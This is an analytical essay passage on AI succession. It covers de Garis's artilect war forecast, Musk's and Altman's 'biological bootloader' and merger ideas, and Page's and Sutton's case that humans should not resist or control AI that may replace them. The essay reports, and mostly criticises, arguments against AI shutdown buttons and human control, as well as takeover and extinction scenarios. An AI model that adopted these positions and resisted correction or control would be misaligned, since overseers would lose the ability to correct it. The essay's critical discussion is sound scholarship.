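The Terrans argue that only a world without artilects would be safe from them. Artilects might respect the people who made them, but nobody could be sure of it, and they might care no more about humans than humans care about mosquitoes. The Terrans would also call the Cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who had never agreed to it. De Garis's version of the Cosmist case has no good answer to this. He added that industry and the armed forces would be hard to stop, but that doesn't show that building artilects is desirable, only that it is likely to happen.

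De Garis used the name Cyborgs for people who want to become artilects themselves. Some of them hoped to prevent the conflict by having everyone merge with machines, but he thought this naive because people would not all change at the same rate. He imagined a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. Only about a trillionth of the baby's thinking would then be human, so in his view she would have killed her baby and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise". He thought Terrans would hate Cyborgs as much as they hated artilects, and might fear them more because Cyborgs looked human.

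De Garis applied the same reasoning to himself. He would have liked to be a god, but he thought his old self would be "drowned" in the far larger mind he would become. He thought it made more sense to build an artilect from scratch and treat it "as though it were my own child". This is very close to Moravec's idea of mind children, but de Garis did not require the child to inherit human culture or expect it to feel any loyalty to its parents.

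De Garis was ambivalent about Cosmism, however, and described himself as Cosmist in private and Terran in public, because he wanted the majority to be able to stop the Cosmists if it chose to. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. He was proud that people might call him the father of the artificial brain, but horrified that they might call him the "father of gigadeath", his word for the deaths of billions. He still continued his research, arguing that robots would be useful for decades before they became dangerous.

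### From household robots to gigadeath

Moravec expected humans to retire comfortably and machines then to take over painlessly. De Garis's Cosmists worship what they build and accept that it may destroy everyone, and he expected other people to kill them for it. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that both men's forecasts have the builders of the new minds escaping into space. In 1990 de Garis had suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, but he admitted that their artilects might come back.

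De Garis expected the conflict to begin with household robots, which would get cleverer every year until their owners began to wonder how clever they would become. Political parties would form, and extremists would assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories. To stop artilects or Cyborgs from becoming too powerful to defeat, the Terrans would seize control of a world government and begin killing Cosmists. The Cosmists would have expected this and armed themselves.

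He estimated the death toll by extending the trend from past wars. By his figures, the Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second World War between 50 and 100 million. The toll therefore grew by a factor of 50 to 100 in the 130 years to 1945. At the same rate, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people, the upper figure being about twice today's population.

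De Garis's trend in war deaths is a poor basis for a forecast. Historians usually put the death toll of the Napoleonic Wars at several million. De Garis also left out the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed at least 20 million people, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. Accounting for these facts would make the trend much less steep. In any case, the trend could only suggest how deadly a great war would be, not whether people would fight one over artilects.

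De Garis also relied on votes he held after his lectures. He had expected about 10% of each audience to favour building artilects despite the risk, but the votes were usually close to even, which he took as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. He found, though, that most people were torn, as he was, and people who can see both sides seem less likely to start a war. The audiences had also chosen to attend a lecture about artilects, so they were not a fair sample of the public.

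### Opinion and politics in 2025 and 2026

De Garis was right that AI would become a political issue. In 2001 he imagined that within about a decade millions of people would own talking robots and start to worry as each model improved on the last. The machines arrived later, as chatbots rather than robots, but Americans did become more worried. The Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 50% in 2025. People used AI despite their worry. In 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* complained that people had gone from discussing extinction to using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

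The public does not divide evenly into Cosmists and Terrans. In a survey of American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% wanted either no superhuman AI at all or none until scientists had shown it to be safe. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. De Garis asked his audiences to answer yes or no, but many people would answer "not yet", which leaves room for compromise.

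Some people hold views close to the Terrans'. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that "a pause is not enough" and that nobody should ever create general superintelligence. He argued that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake. Other opponents have signed open letters, drafted bills and written books. The closest proposal to a Terran first strike came from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to enforce a ban by bombing data centres that broke it. He wanted governments to do this under an international agreement, and the targets would be computers rather than people who disagreed with him.

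The Cosmists are harder to identify. De Garis defined them as people who favour building artilects and accept the risk that humanity will be wiped out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic come close to this definition, since they signed a statement in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and their companies have kept building more powerful systems. But they say they want AI to benefit people and remain under control. Someone who builds AI to cure diseases or stay ahead of a competitor could accept strict safety rules more easily than someone who thinks he is building a god.

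The forecast's assumptions about governments also seem to conflict. In his book, de Garis expected rivalry between the United States and China to keep both countries building cleverer military machines. That rivalry is real and is one of the main obstacles to a ban. But his Terrans start the war by taking over a world government, which he thought would probably exist by the middle of the century. A world government strong enough to be worth seizing could presumably have ended the arms race. Without one, a war over AI would more likely be between countries than between supporters of two philosophies spread across the world.

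Military writers have begun to take such divisions seriously. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) describes three competing "AI tribes" and argues that conventional strategy cannot contain machines cleverer than people. But nothing in the politics of 2025 and 2026 shows large groups preparing to kill each other over AI, let alone on the scale of de Garis's "gigadeath".

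Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* describes a ninety-minute interview in 2026, apparently with Yampolskiy, in which de Garis was still torn between admiration for artilects and fear of them. He doubted that people could keep control of machines that improve themselves, but current AI systems had impressed him so much that he treated them almost as intellectual companions.

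## Humanity as a "biological bootloader": Musk and Altman

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the comparison of humanity to a bootloader famous in 2014. The Lifeboat Foundation used it in its title for the 2026 interview with de Garis, "Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?" A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on. It prepares the machine, loads the operating system and then goes inactive, as *The Silicon Man*, Arena's essay on Musk's use of the term, explains. If humanity is a "biological bootloader", people are needed to start digital intelligence but not to keep it going.

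In both the bootloader comparison and Moravec's comparison with children, machines come after humans and could not have started without them, but the two comparisons have little else in common.

| | Parent and child | Bootloader and operating system |
|---|---|---|
| What passes between them | Genes, and usually much of an upbringing | Control of the computer and a few settings |
| The earlier one afterwards | Often lives for decades and still matters to the child | Sits idle |
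| What they owe each other | Care, at first from the parent and later often from the child | Nothing |

The word "bootloader" suggests a succession in which the machines are not humanity's kin and have no reason to remember people or look after them. Most people would think badly of a child who ignored his parents, but an operating system that ignores its bootloader is working normally.

The comparison is inaccurate for today's AI in one important way. A bootloader contributes none of the operating system's code, whereas AI models, as Arena points out, learn from human writing. This fits Moravec's account better than Musk's.

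The comparison also suggests that people have a purpose. Programmers write a bootloader to load another system, but nobody designed humans to produce AI. Arena argues that a purpose needs no designer, since a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts even though it evolved, and concludes that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. But finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive, whereas no human ancestor survived because its descendants would one day build computers. Arena itself mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of people who learn that aliens bred them for food. Few people would accept that purpose as the meaning of their lives.

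Arena tries to make the role more attractive by comparing it to that of immigrants who left their cultures behind to give their children a better life. But those immigrants were parents, so the comparison brings back the idea of kinship, which the word "bootloader" leaves out.

### From a fear to a forecast

Musk first used the phrase to express a fear. In early August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book about how machines might come to dominate humans, and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* also quotes his follow-up, posted on 3 August: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable".

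According to Arena, Musk's worry went back to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars could carry on civilisation if a catastrophe struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars, which Musk had not considered. Musk also quarrelled about the danger with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who was much less worried.

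It is unclear who first called humanity a bootloader. On 30 September 2014, Tim Tyler wrote on the blog that carries *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* that many AI experts thought humans might act as an "organic bootloader" for superintelligent machines. This was eight weeks after Musk's post, so Tyler may have got the word from him. Tyler had been writing since at least 2010 about "memetic takeover", his term for culture and machines displacing DNA, but his earlier posts on the blog describe the idea without using the word "bootloader".

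Other writers had used different images for much the same idea. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the psychologist Susan Blackmore wrote that evolution was using people as "a stepping stone" while they thought they were making clever tools for their own benefit. Cairns-Smith's image of a scaffold, which builders remove once the arch can stand, is older still.

Musk later dropped the word "hope", telling the podcaster Joe Rogan in a 2018 interview, "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively" (reproduced on organism.earth). On 29 August 2019 he discussed AI in Shanghai with Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, by Boreham and Ding, includes a transcript in which Musk explains that a bootloader is the smallest piece of code a computer needs to start. He said biology had to come first because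 silicon circuits could not have evolved by themselves. He did not know whether such rapid change was good or bad. Ma then changed the subject to Mars.

Musk also applied the computing term to children. In the same conversation, according to Teslarati, he said humans have a "20-year boot sequence", which was one reason he worried about falling birth rates.

On 2 April 2025 Musk wrote that it "increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, in the critical newsletter Oligarch Watch, took this to mean that the point of humanity is to create its own replacement. But the post only predicts what will happen, without calling it good. In 2014 Musk had made nearly the same prediction with obvious dismay and said he hoped to be wrong, a hope he did not repeat in the 2025 post.

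Musk has also suggested that humans could remain useful after machines take over most thinking. In May 2024, Nordot reported, he expected biological intelligence to fall below 1% of all intelligence but thought it could still serve as a "backstop". His reason, which Oligarch Watch quotes, was that silicon circuit boards do badly in the elements. This fits the bootloader comparison, because a computer keeps its bootloader in storage and needs it again at every restart. The circuits' weakness would give machines a practical reason to keep some people alive, though only until they could build hardier ones.

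### Musk's brain interface

Musk wanted to counter the danger by connecting people to the machines. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* reported that he proposed a "neural lace", an electronic layer in the brain, at a technology conference in 2016. The same year he co-founded Neuralink to develop brain implants.

Musk explained how his fear of AI was connected to the implant in a 2018 television interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said that humans had pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much cleverer than them, and that humans could end up the same way. Neuralink's long-term aim was therefore "symbiosis" with AI, which he thought was about a decade away. He also wanted to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising AI. In Shanghai he summarised the case for symbiosis as "If you can't beat 'em, join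 'em."

Musk thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people communicate. He told Ma that human speech carries perhaps a few hundred bits a second, whereas a computer can easily send a terabit, or 10¹² bits. Taking 300 bits a second for speech:

10¹² bits ÷ 300 bits per second ≈ 3.3 × 10⁹ seconds

A person would need about a century to say what a computer sends in one second. Musk said that for a computer, listening to people would be like talking to a tree. He made the same comparison in a 2024 interview, which muskwiki quotes, and said that a person's output averages less than one bit a second over a whole day.

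A faster connection would remove this obstacle only if people had much more to say. The experiments that Minsky relied on found that people retain no more than about 2 bits a second for long, even though their eyes take in far more. If thinking and learning are slow too, an implant that only carries signals would leave a person nearly as far behind computers as before. The computer would have to do most of the thinking, and it would then be unclear in what sense the person had kept up.

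In reply, Musk describes the cortex, which does most of the brain's reasoning, as working mainly to satisfy the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and motivation. AI could become a third layer that serves the other two. People would supply the will, and the AI would supply most of the intelligence. If billions of people joined in, he said in remarks collected by organism.earth, the future would be "the sum of human will".

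This is his best argument for the interface, because it gives people something to do after the machines have overtaken them and offers an example of a cleverer system serving a simpler one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI that can run in a data centre does not depend on its user in this way, so engineers would have to give it the goal of serving its user. They would face the same problem with an AI that was not connected to a brain.

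### Altman's "The Merge"

Sam Altman founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015 and now runs it. In a short 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, he wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". He then wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out how to merge with it successfully.

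Farmer and Belin had made a similar claim about humanity being first in 1990, but they wrote of a successor. Altman's "descendants" sounds warmer, and he did not say whether it covers both possibilities. If people design a digital intelligence that leaves them behind, it is presumably still their descendant. In that case humanity would be both bootloader and parent, and Altman feared that its descendants would have no further use for it.

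Altman thought superhuman AI would arrive unless people destroyed themselves first, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. He thought it would be safer for humans and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario".

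Altman's argument assumes that AI would want to be dominant, which he did not try to show. It also assumes that joining two groups ends their rivalry, although humans belong to one species and still fight each other. And a merger would protect people only from the AI they had merged with, because someone else could still build a separate AI that did not care about anyone.

Altman's idea of a merger was also very broad. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believed it had already begun, since phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. By this standard a great many people had merged with AI by 2026. But a chatbot remains separate from its user, who has no control over what the company trains it to do next, so it is hard to see why a merger in this loose sense would prevent a conflict.

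Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley had humans and machines merging between 2025 and 2075 or, failing that, AI or a genetically enhanced species surpassing humans in that period. He gave no date of his own but expected it sooner than most people thought. He argued that computer hardware was improving exponentially and that the number of clever people working on AI was also growing exponentially, and warned that "double exponential functions get away from you fast".

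That is not quite what a double exponential is. Suppose that computing power and the number of researchers each double every two years, and that progress depends on the two multiplied together. After t years the product has grown by a factor of:

2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^t

It doubles every year, which is faster than either alone but still ordinary exponential growth. In a double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), the doubling time keeps shrinking. That requires progress to speed up further progress. Altman mentioned this elsewhere in the post, where AI "figures out how to build even better chips", so his warning depends on something like Good's intelligence explosion.

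The philosophical disagreement is about whether the merger would save humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the human species would disappear even in Altman's good outcome. That is true if humanity is a biological species and everybody merges. Kurzweil would answer that merged people are still human, but Altman does not discuss in his post what would make them human.

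### What they say now

On 15 January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface company. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) accuses him of presenting an investment pitch as a prophecy, while The Debrief connects the company with his 2017 post. Altman now has a financial interest in people believing that they need to merge with machines, though he was already making the argument in 2017.

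He has also changed how he describes AI. The Nation (2026) contrasted the post with his more recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". A merger could count as augmentation, but describing AI as a tool is different from describing it as a descendant. In November 2026 he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

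Musk has moved towards acceptance. In July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would still want to be there to see it, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. A year later he told *The Economist* that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He saw no way to stop AI and sometimes thought that people should not press a stop button even if they had one, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. That comes close to the weaker form of successionism, which holds that people should not resist, although Musk wants humans to survive and prosper.

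Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk Hassabis's old question of why a dangerous AI would not follow people to Mars. This time Musk said he was not sure that AI was the main risk. The important thing, he said, was for intelligence and consciousness to continue, ideally including the human kind. He called himself "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

Musk also returned to the language of parenthood, which, unlike the bootloader metaphor, allows humans to ask something of their creation. He planned to tell Grok, the AI model made by his company xAI, "Hey, Grok, that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." But he relied more on the AI's curiosity than on its gratitude, arguing that an AI built to understand the universe would want to see what became of humanity, since people are more interesting than rocks.

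Patel replied that humans also try to understand the universe, yet do not help chimpanzees spread. Musk pointed out that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set aside protected areas for them. In 2018 he had compared the jungles where apes still live to "big cages" and offered Neuralink as a way for humans to avoid the same fate.

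## Larry Page, Richard Sutton and succession as the next step in evolution

Larry Page, the Google co-founder who quarrelled with Musk about AI, reportedly told him that digital life was the next stage of evolution and that people had no good reason to hold it back. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has publicly defended a similar view for more than a decade. Like Moravec, both men welcome succession, but they base their case more on machines' place in the history of the universe than on what machines would inherit from people.

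### What Page told Musk

The fullest eyewitness account comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) described a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Tegmark and Page discussed whether intelligent machines would have to be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring. Later that night, Page and Musk began a long debate about AI as a growing circle of guests listened.

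According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic ...", and that if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Page wanted life to spread through the galaxy and thought it could do so only in digital form. He worried mainly that fear of AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

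The philosopher Peter Singer made the word, usually spelled "speciesist", familiar in the 1970s by arguing that an animal's suffering matters as much as the same amount of human suffering. His argument applies only to beings that can suffer. If a machine feels nothing, preferring people to it is no more a prejudice than preferring people to cars. Page's charge therefore holds only if machines are conscious, which is the question he had dismissed at dinner. He may have meant only that consciousness doesn't affect what a machine will do, which is Tegmark's own view, but it matters greatly to whether the machine's future is worth as much as humanity's.

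Accounts of the quarrel give three different years. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, in an extract published by TIME, places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. A *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation whose interviewees included two of the party's guests, gives July 2015. Musk gave 2013 when he first sued OpenAI in 2024, but on 28 April 2026 he testified that the conversation took place in 2015, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

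The evidence for 2015 is much stronger. Tegmark was there, specified the day and published his account two years later. Isaacson got at least part of his story from Musk, according to Fortune (2023), and Musk's 2024 version repeats Isaacson's wording almost exactly, so the two should count as one source. Musk and Page may still have had a similar argument in 2013, since Isaacson wrote that Musk raised the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

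It is harder to establish exactly what Page said. Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (quoted in Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, 2026). Neither Tegmark nor Metz and colleagues reported Page accepting human extinction. In Metz and colleagues' account, Page expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. The harshest version therefore depends on Musk, who gave it almost eleven years later in a lawsuit where it helped explain why he had founded OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not show whether the jurors believed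 him about Page.

Page has never given his own account. But in 2014 he told the interviewer Charlie Rose at TED that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", and he called this a worthy goal. This suggests that he cared whether humanity survived, though he may just have been speaking kindly of a friend.

Even the milder version of Page's argument has a gap, because the minds that are best at getting resources need not be wise, kind or even conscious. Smallpox was natural too, so being natural doesn't make something desirable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk, in his testimony, compared AI to a "very smart child" whose parents can teach it honesty and integrity, but whom nobody can control once it grows up. Both men therefore thought that trying to control such minds for ever was a mistake or impossible, but they disagreed about whether good values would develop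 by themselves.

### Sutton's case against control

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In January 2015, six months before the Napa party, he gave what Tegmark called a passionate defence of a view like Page's at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico.

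In a talk that year, quoted in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". But humans could give way to something else over a million years without anyone being killed, so someone can accept that humanity won't last forever and still object to AI killing people.

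Sutton developed his case in two talks in 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises the first, which he gave at a conference in Toronto. Researchers usually try to give AI systems goals that match people's, but Sutton thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones. People with different goals live together, and he thought people and AIs could do the same. He did not want self-driving cars to choose their own goals, but he suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. He also thought it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves. Moravec's retirement plan, in which contented robots serve people and have no vote, is the sort of arrangement he objected to.

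Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, replied that there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to get away from thinking in terms of dominance. But Agüera y Arcas's claim is wrong. People hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries of settling there. They killed the moa for food and had no wish to dominate them, so an AI without any urge to dominate people could still be dangerous.

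The second talk, "AI Succession", was for a conference in Shanghai that July. In it Sutton said that "we should not resist succession". Obsolete also quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence", but Sutton was borrowing those words from Moravec's 1998 book *Robot*. In the book, Moravec wrote that the prospect alarmed him less than it did many others, because he considered the machines humanity's "mind children". He thought people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once they themselves had nothing left to contribute.

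Sutton's machines would get less from their parents than Moravec's. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a later talk, Sutton predicted that AI would stop relying on human data and learn from its own experience. Today's language models inherit human culture, much as Moravec wanted, but Sutton regards them as a dead end. A machine that discovered almost everything for itself might be impressive, but it would hardly be an heir by Moravec's standard. It could still study human culture as part of its experience, but it might do so without adopting much of it.

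In the same abstract, Sutton compared the politics of AI with the politics of people, and in both he wanted decentralised cooperation instead of central control driven by fear. He expanded on this in a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that whoever held such control might abuse it. He blamed the dangers of AI on people. He argued that someone who grows up where cooperation is not rewarded will not cooperate, so he proposed changing the world that AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves.

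His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but cooperation pays only under certain conditions. Game theorists study these with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a machine gets R in every round in which it and people cooperate. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount, T, once. People then refuse to deal with it again, and it gets P a round by itself. Cooperation is worthwhile for the machine only if the chance of another round, p, is high enough:

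p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the machine should cooperate as long as p is at least 50%. If it becomes capable enough to do nearly as well without people, raising P to 2.9, p must be at least 95%. If P rises above 3, the machine does better alone and no value of p is high enough. Sutton's proposal could therefore work well while machines and people need each other, but he expects machines to become far more capable than people. People would then have to rely on the machines caring about them, and he has ruled out insisting on that.

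### Four ages of the universe

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton set his argument within a four-stage history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets could give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He thought people should be proud of starting this last stage.

He distinguished the last two stages by how new things come about. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child, though nobody really understands intelligence. A designer understands what he is making, so he can change it on purpose and much faster. People already design buildings and machines, but an intelligent machine would be the first designed thing able to design others. Eventually AIs might design all new AIs, and replication might no longer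 be needed.

Tegmark proposed a very similar scheme in *Life 3.0*. Bacteria are Life 1.0, whose bodies and behaviour both evolve. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can redesign their "software" by learning but are mostly stuck with their bodies. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign both. Yet Tegmark's institute campaigns for limits on AI. Someone can therefore accept this cosmic history without welcoming what comes next, so Sutton needs a further reason to be proud of it.

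Sutton's series, like de Garis's story about bacteria, is a better argument for coexistence than for replacement. Dust still exists alongside stars, and life still depends on a planet and a star.

The contrast between replication and design is also less clear than Sutton made it. Engineers design how a neural network learns but not what it learns, and they understand the result poorly. Sutton's most influential essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), argues that researchers should stop building human knowledge into AI and let it learn by itself. This is good advice for making AI capable, but following it produces minds that their makers do not understand, just as he says parents do not understand the minds of their children. He could answer that understanding the learning procedure is enough, but parents would not feel that they understood their child just because they knew how the brain works.

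Designed minds would probably replicate too. In a 2026 interview, Sutton himself said that digital agents would be easy to copy, and that people would copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning rather than train each robot from scratch. Copies that varied and competed for computers would be subject to natural selection, as living things are.

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented long short-term memory, a type of neural network, in the 1990s, also sees AI as a cosmic event. In a 2017 essay for *Scientific American*, he predicted that most advanced AIs would leave for space, where there is far more material than on Earth and far more energy, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. He expected self-replicating robot factories to spread through the asteroid belt and then, within a few million years, through the galaxy. He did not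 expect humans to play a significant part in this, but he has said that people can find beauty in being a small part of the universe's progress towards greater complexity.

Schmidhuber is right that the Earth catches only a tiny share of the Sun's light, roughly one part in 2.2 billion. He treats this as a reason to expect that AIs would mostly leave people alone, since nearly everything they want is somewhere else. But the first factories would have to be built with materials from the Earth, and a machine that tried to capture all the Sun's energy could block the small share that keeps people alive without landing here. Complexity is also a strange thing to take comfort in, since a more complex place can be a worse one, as a battlefield is compared with a meadow.

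### Children by choice

Sutton also told Patel that people can decide how they are related to AI. They can call AIs their offspring and celebrate the AIs' achievements, or they can say the machines are "not us" and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he found it odd that people could choose a feeling they held so strongly.

Adoption shows that kinship can be partly a matter of choice. But people who adopt a child also promise to bring it up, and Sutton spoke only of pride. If people are free to call AIs their children whatever the AIs are like, as his remark suggests, calling them children is no evidence that they will turn out well.

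Patel made much the same objection, pointing out that Nazis were human, yet people who knew that the next generation would be Nazis would be very worried about handing power to them. Counting AIs as part of humanity would therefore not make them acceptable successors. He had already agreed with Sutton that succession was inevitable, so they were arguing only about how people should feel about it and what they should try to do.

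Sutton first replied that most people already have very little influence over the world, since they do not control nuclear weapons or even their own governments. That is true, but a German with no influence in 1933 still had good reason to fear the Nazis. Having little power is not a reason to be content with having less. Sutton, whose work helped make modern AI possible, also has more influence over AI than almost anyone.

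Sutton then said that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think things are now, and that he thought things were "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change he was getting. Sutton had no real reply to this.

Sutton next criticized entitlement about the future. He thought it "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the whole future go their way, because other people want different futures and the result will be conflict. He advised people to concentrate on their families and their own goals. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to plan the next million years, but people who ask not to be replaced are asking for much less, and many of them are thinking of their families. The criticism also applies to those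 who build successors, since they are choosing a future for everybody else.

Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat a child. They do not decide that their son will be president, but they try to make him honest and unwilling to do harm in case he ever has power. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but said this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted that, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

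This was his best reply, because a takeover by anything like the Nazis would not be voluntary, but it conflicts with much of what he says elsewhere. People can freely agree to succession only if they can refuse it, and to refuse it they would need some way to stop the machines or the companies that build them. Yet Sutton has told people not to resist succession and has warned against the controls that might let them. If succession is also inevitable, their consent could affect how it happens but not whether it does.

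He ended by saying that children will always have values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. Most parents learn to live with this when it means a new religion or an unsuitable marriage, as it usually does, but they would not accept a child who became a murderer. Human values also vary within limits, because every generation is born with much the same needs and feelings, and nothing guarantees that AIs would stay within those limits. Sutton gave Patel good reasons not to try to control everything, but he did not answer Patel's objection, because he did not show why people should accept a successor with terrible values.

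Sutton used the comparison with children more bluntly in the *Wall Street Journal* essay that Slashdot excerpts. He asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would be appalled, but only because the button would kill the child. A computer can save an AI's state, stop it and restart it later, which is closer to sending a child to bed. Parents also have great power over small children, and society can still imprison them when they grow up.

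The essay's writer then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. He replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", and that most species go extinct eventually. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought their extinction would be acceptable. He did not say who would judge whether they were, and if the AIs did, they would stand to gain from deciding against people.

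By 2026 Sutton had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build machines that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton replied, and he predicted that the world would become more exciting and interesting for them. He was speaking to venture capitalists, who would not have welcomed a yes. The future he predicted was much gentler than the one he described in 2015, when he asked an audience to imagine that AI had killed them all. But his reply is compatible with succession, because people could lose their leading place and still live interesting lives.

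## Which machines would count as heirs

Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that people can choose whether to think of AIs as their offspring. Other writers have looked for something in the machines themselves that would settle the matter. They often confuse whether a machine descends from humanity with whether a future that belonged to it would be good. These questions can have different answers, because a descendant can be cruel, and a kind alien species could make excellent use of the galaxy without being related to us.

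The proposals disagree about machines that carry on human culture but feel nothing. Suppose that humans have died out and such machines have kept every human library, studied the books, added to them and spread through the galaxy. Hans Moravec thought that whatever carries on human culture is humanity's descendant, so by his standard these machines are heirs, as long as they use the libraries rather than just guard them. He might have doubted that such a case could arise, since he thought that a robot able to simulate itself already had a kind of consciousness.

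### Descendants with strange values

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks people should accept descendants whose values differ greatly from their own. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he wrote that human-level AIs would not be competing aliens but "literally our descendants". He argued in five steps:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of that person code for behaviour, both the person's own and that of descendants.
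2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this broad sense have been in culture rather than DNA.
3. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value such things as laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty.
4. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these features on.
5. AIs will therefore pass on people's genes, which makes them people's descendants.

The machines in the example would count as heirs if they still told jokes and held elections, because Hanson defined genes by the behaviour they produce, not by what anyone feels.

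Tim Tyler, who himself expects machines to take over, objected in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that Hanson had confused different kinds of descent. The distinction matters because Hanson also called fighting one's descendants a "huge evolutionary mistake". People evolved to love their children because children carry their DNA, and AIs carry none. Hanson could appeal to the selection of ideas instead, but that favours whatever spreads, which nobody is obliged to want.

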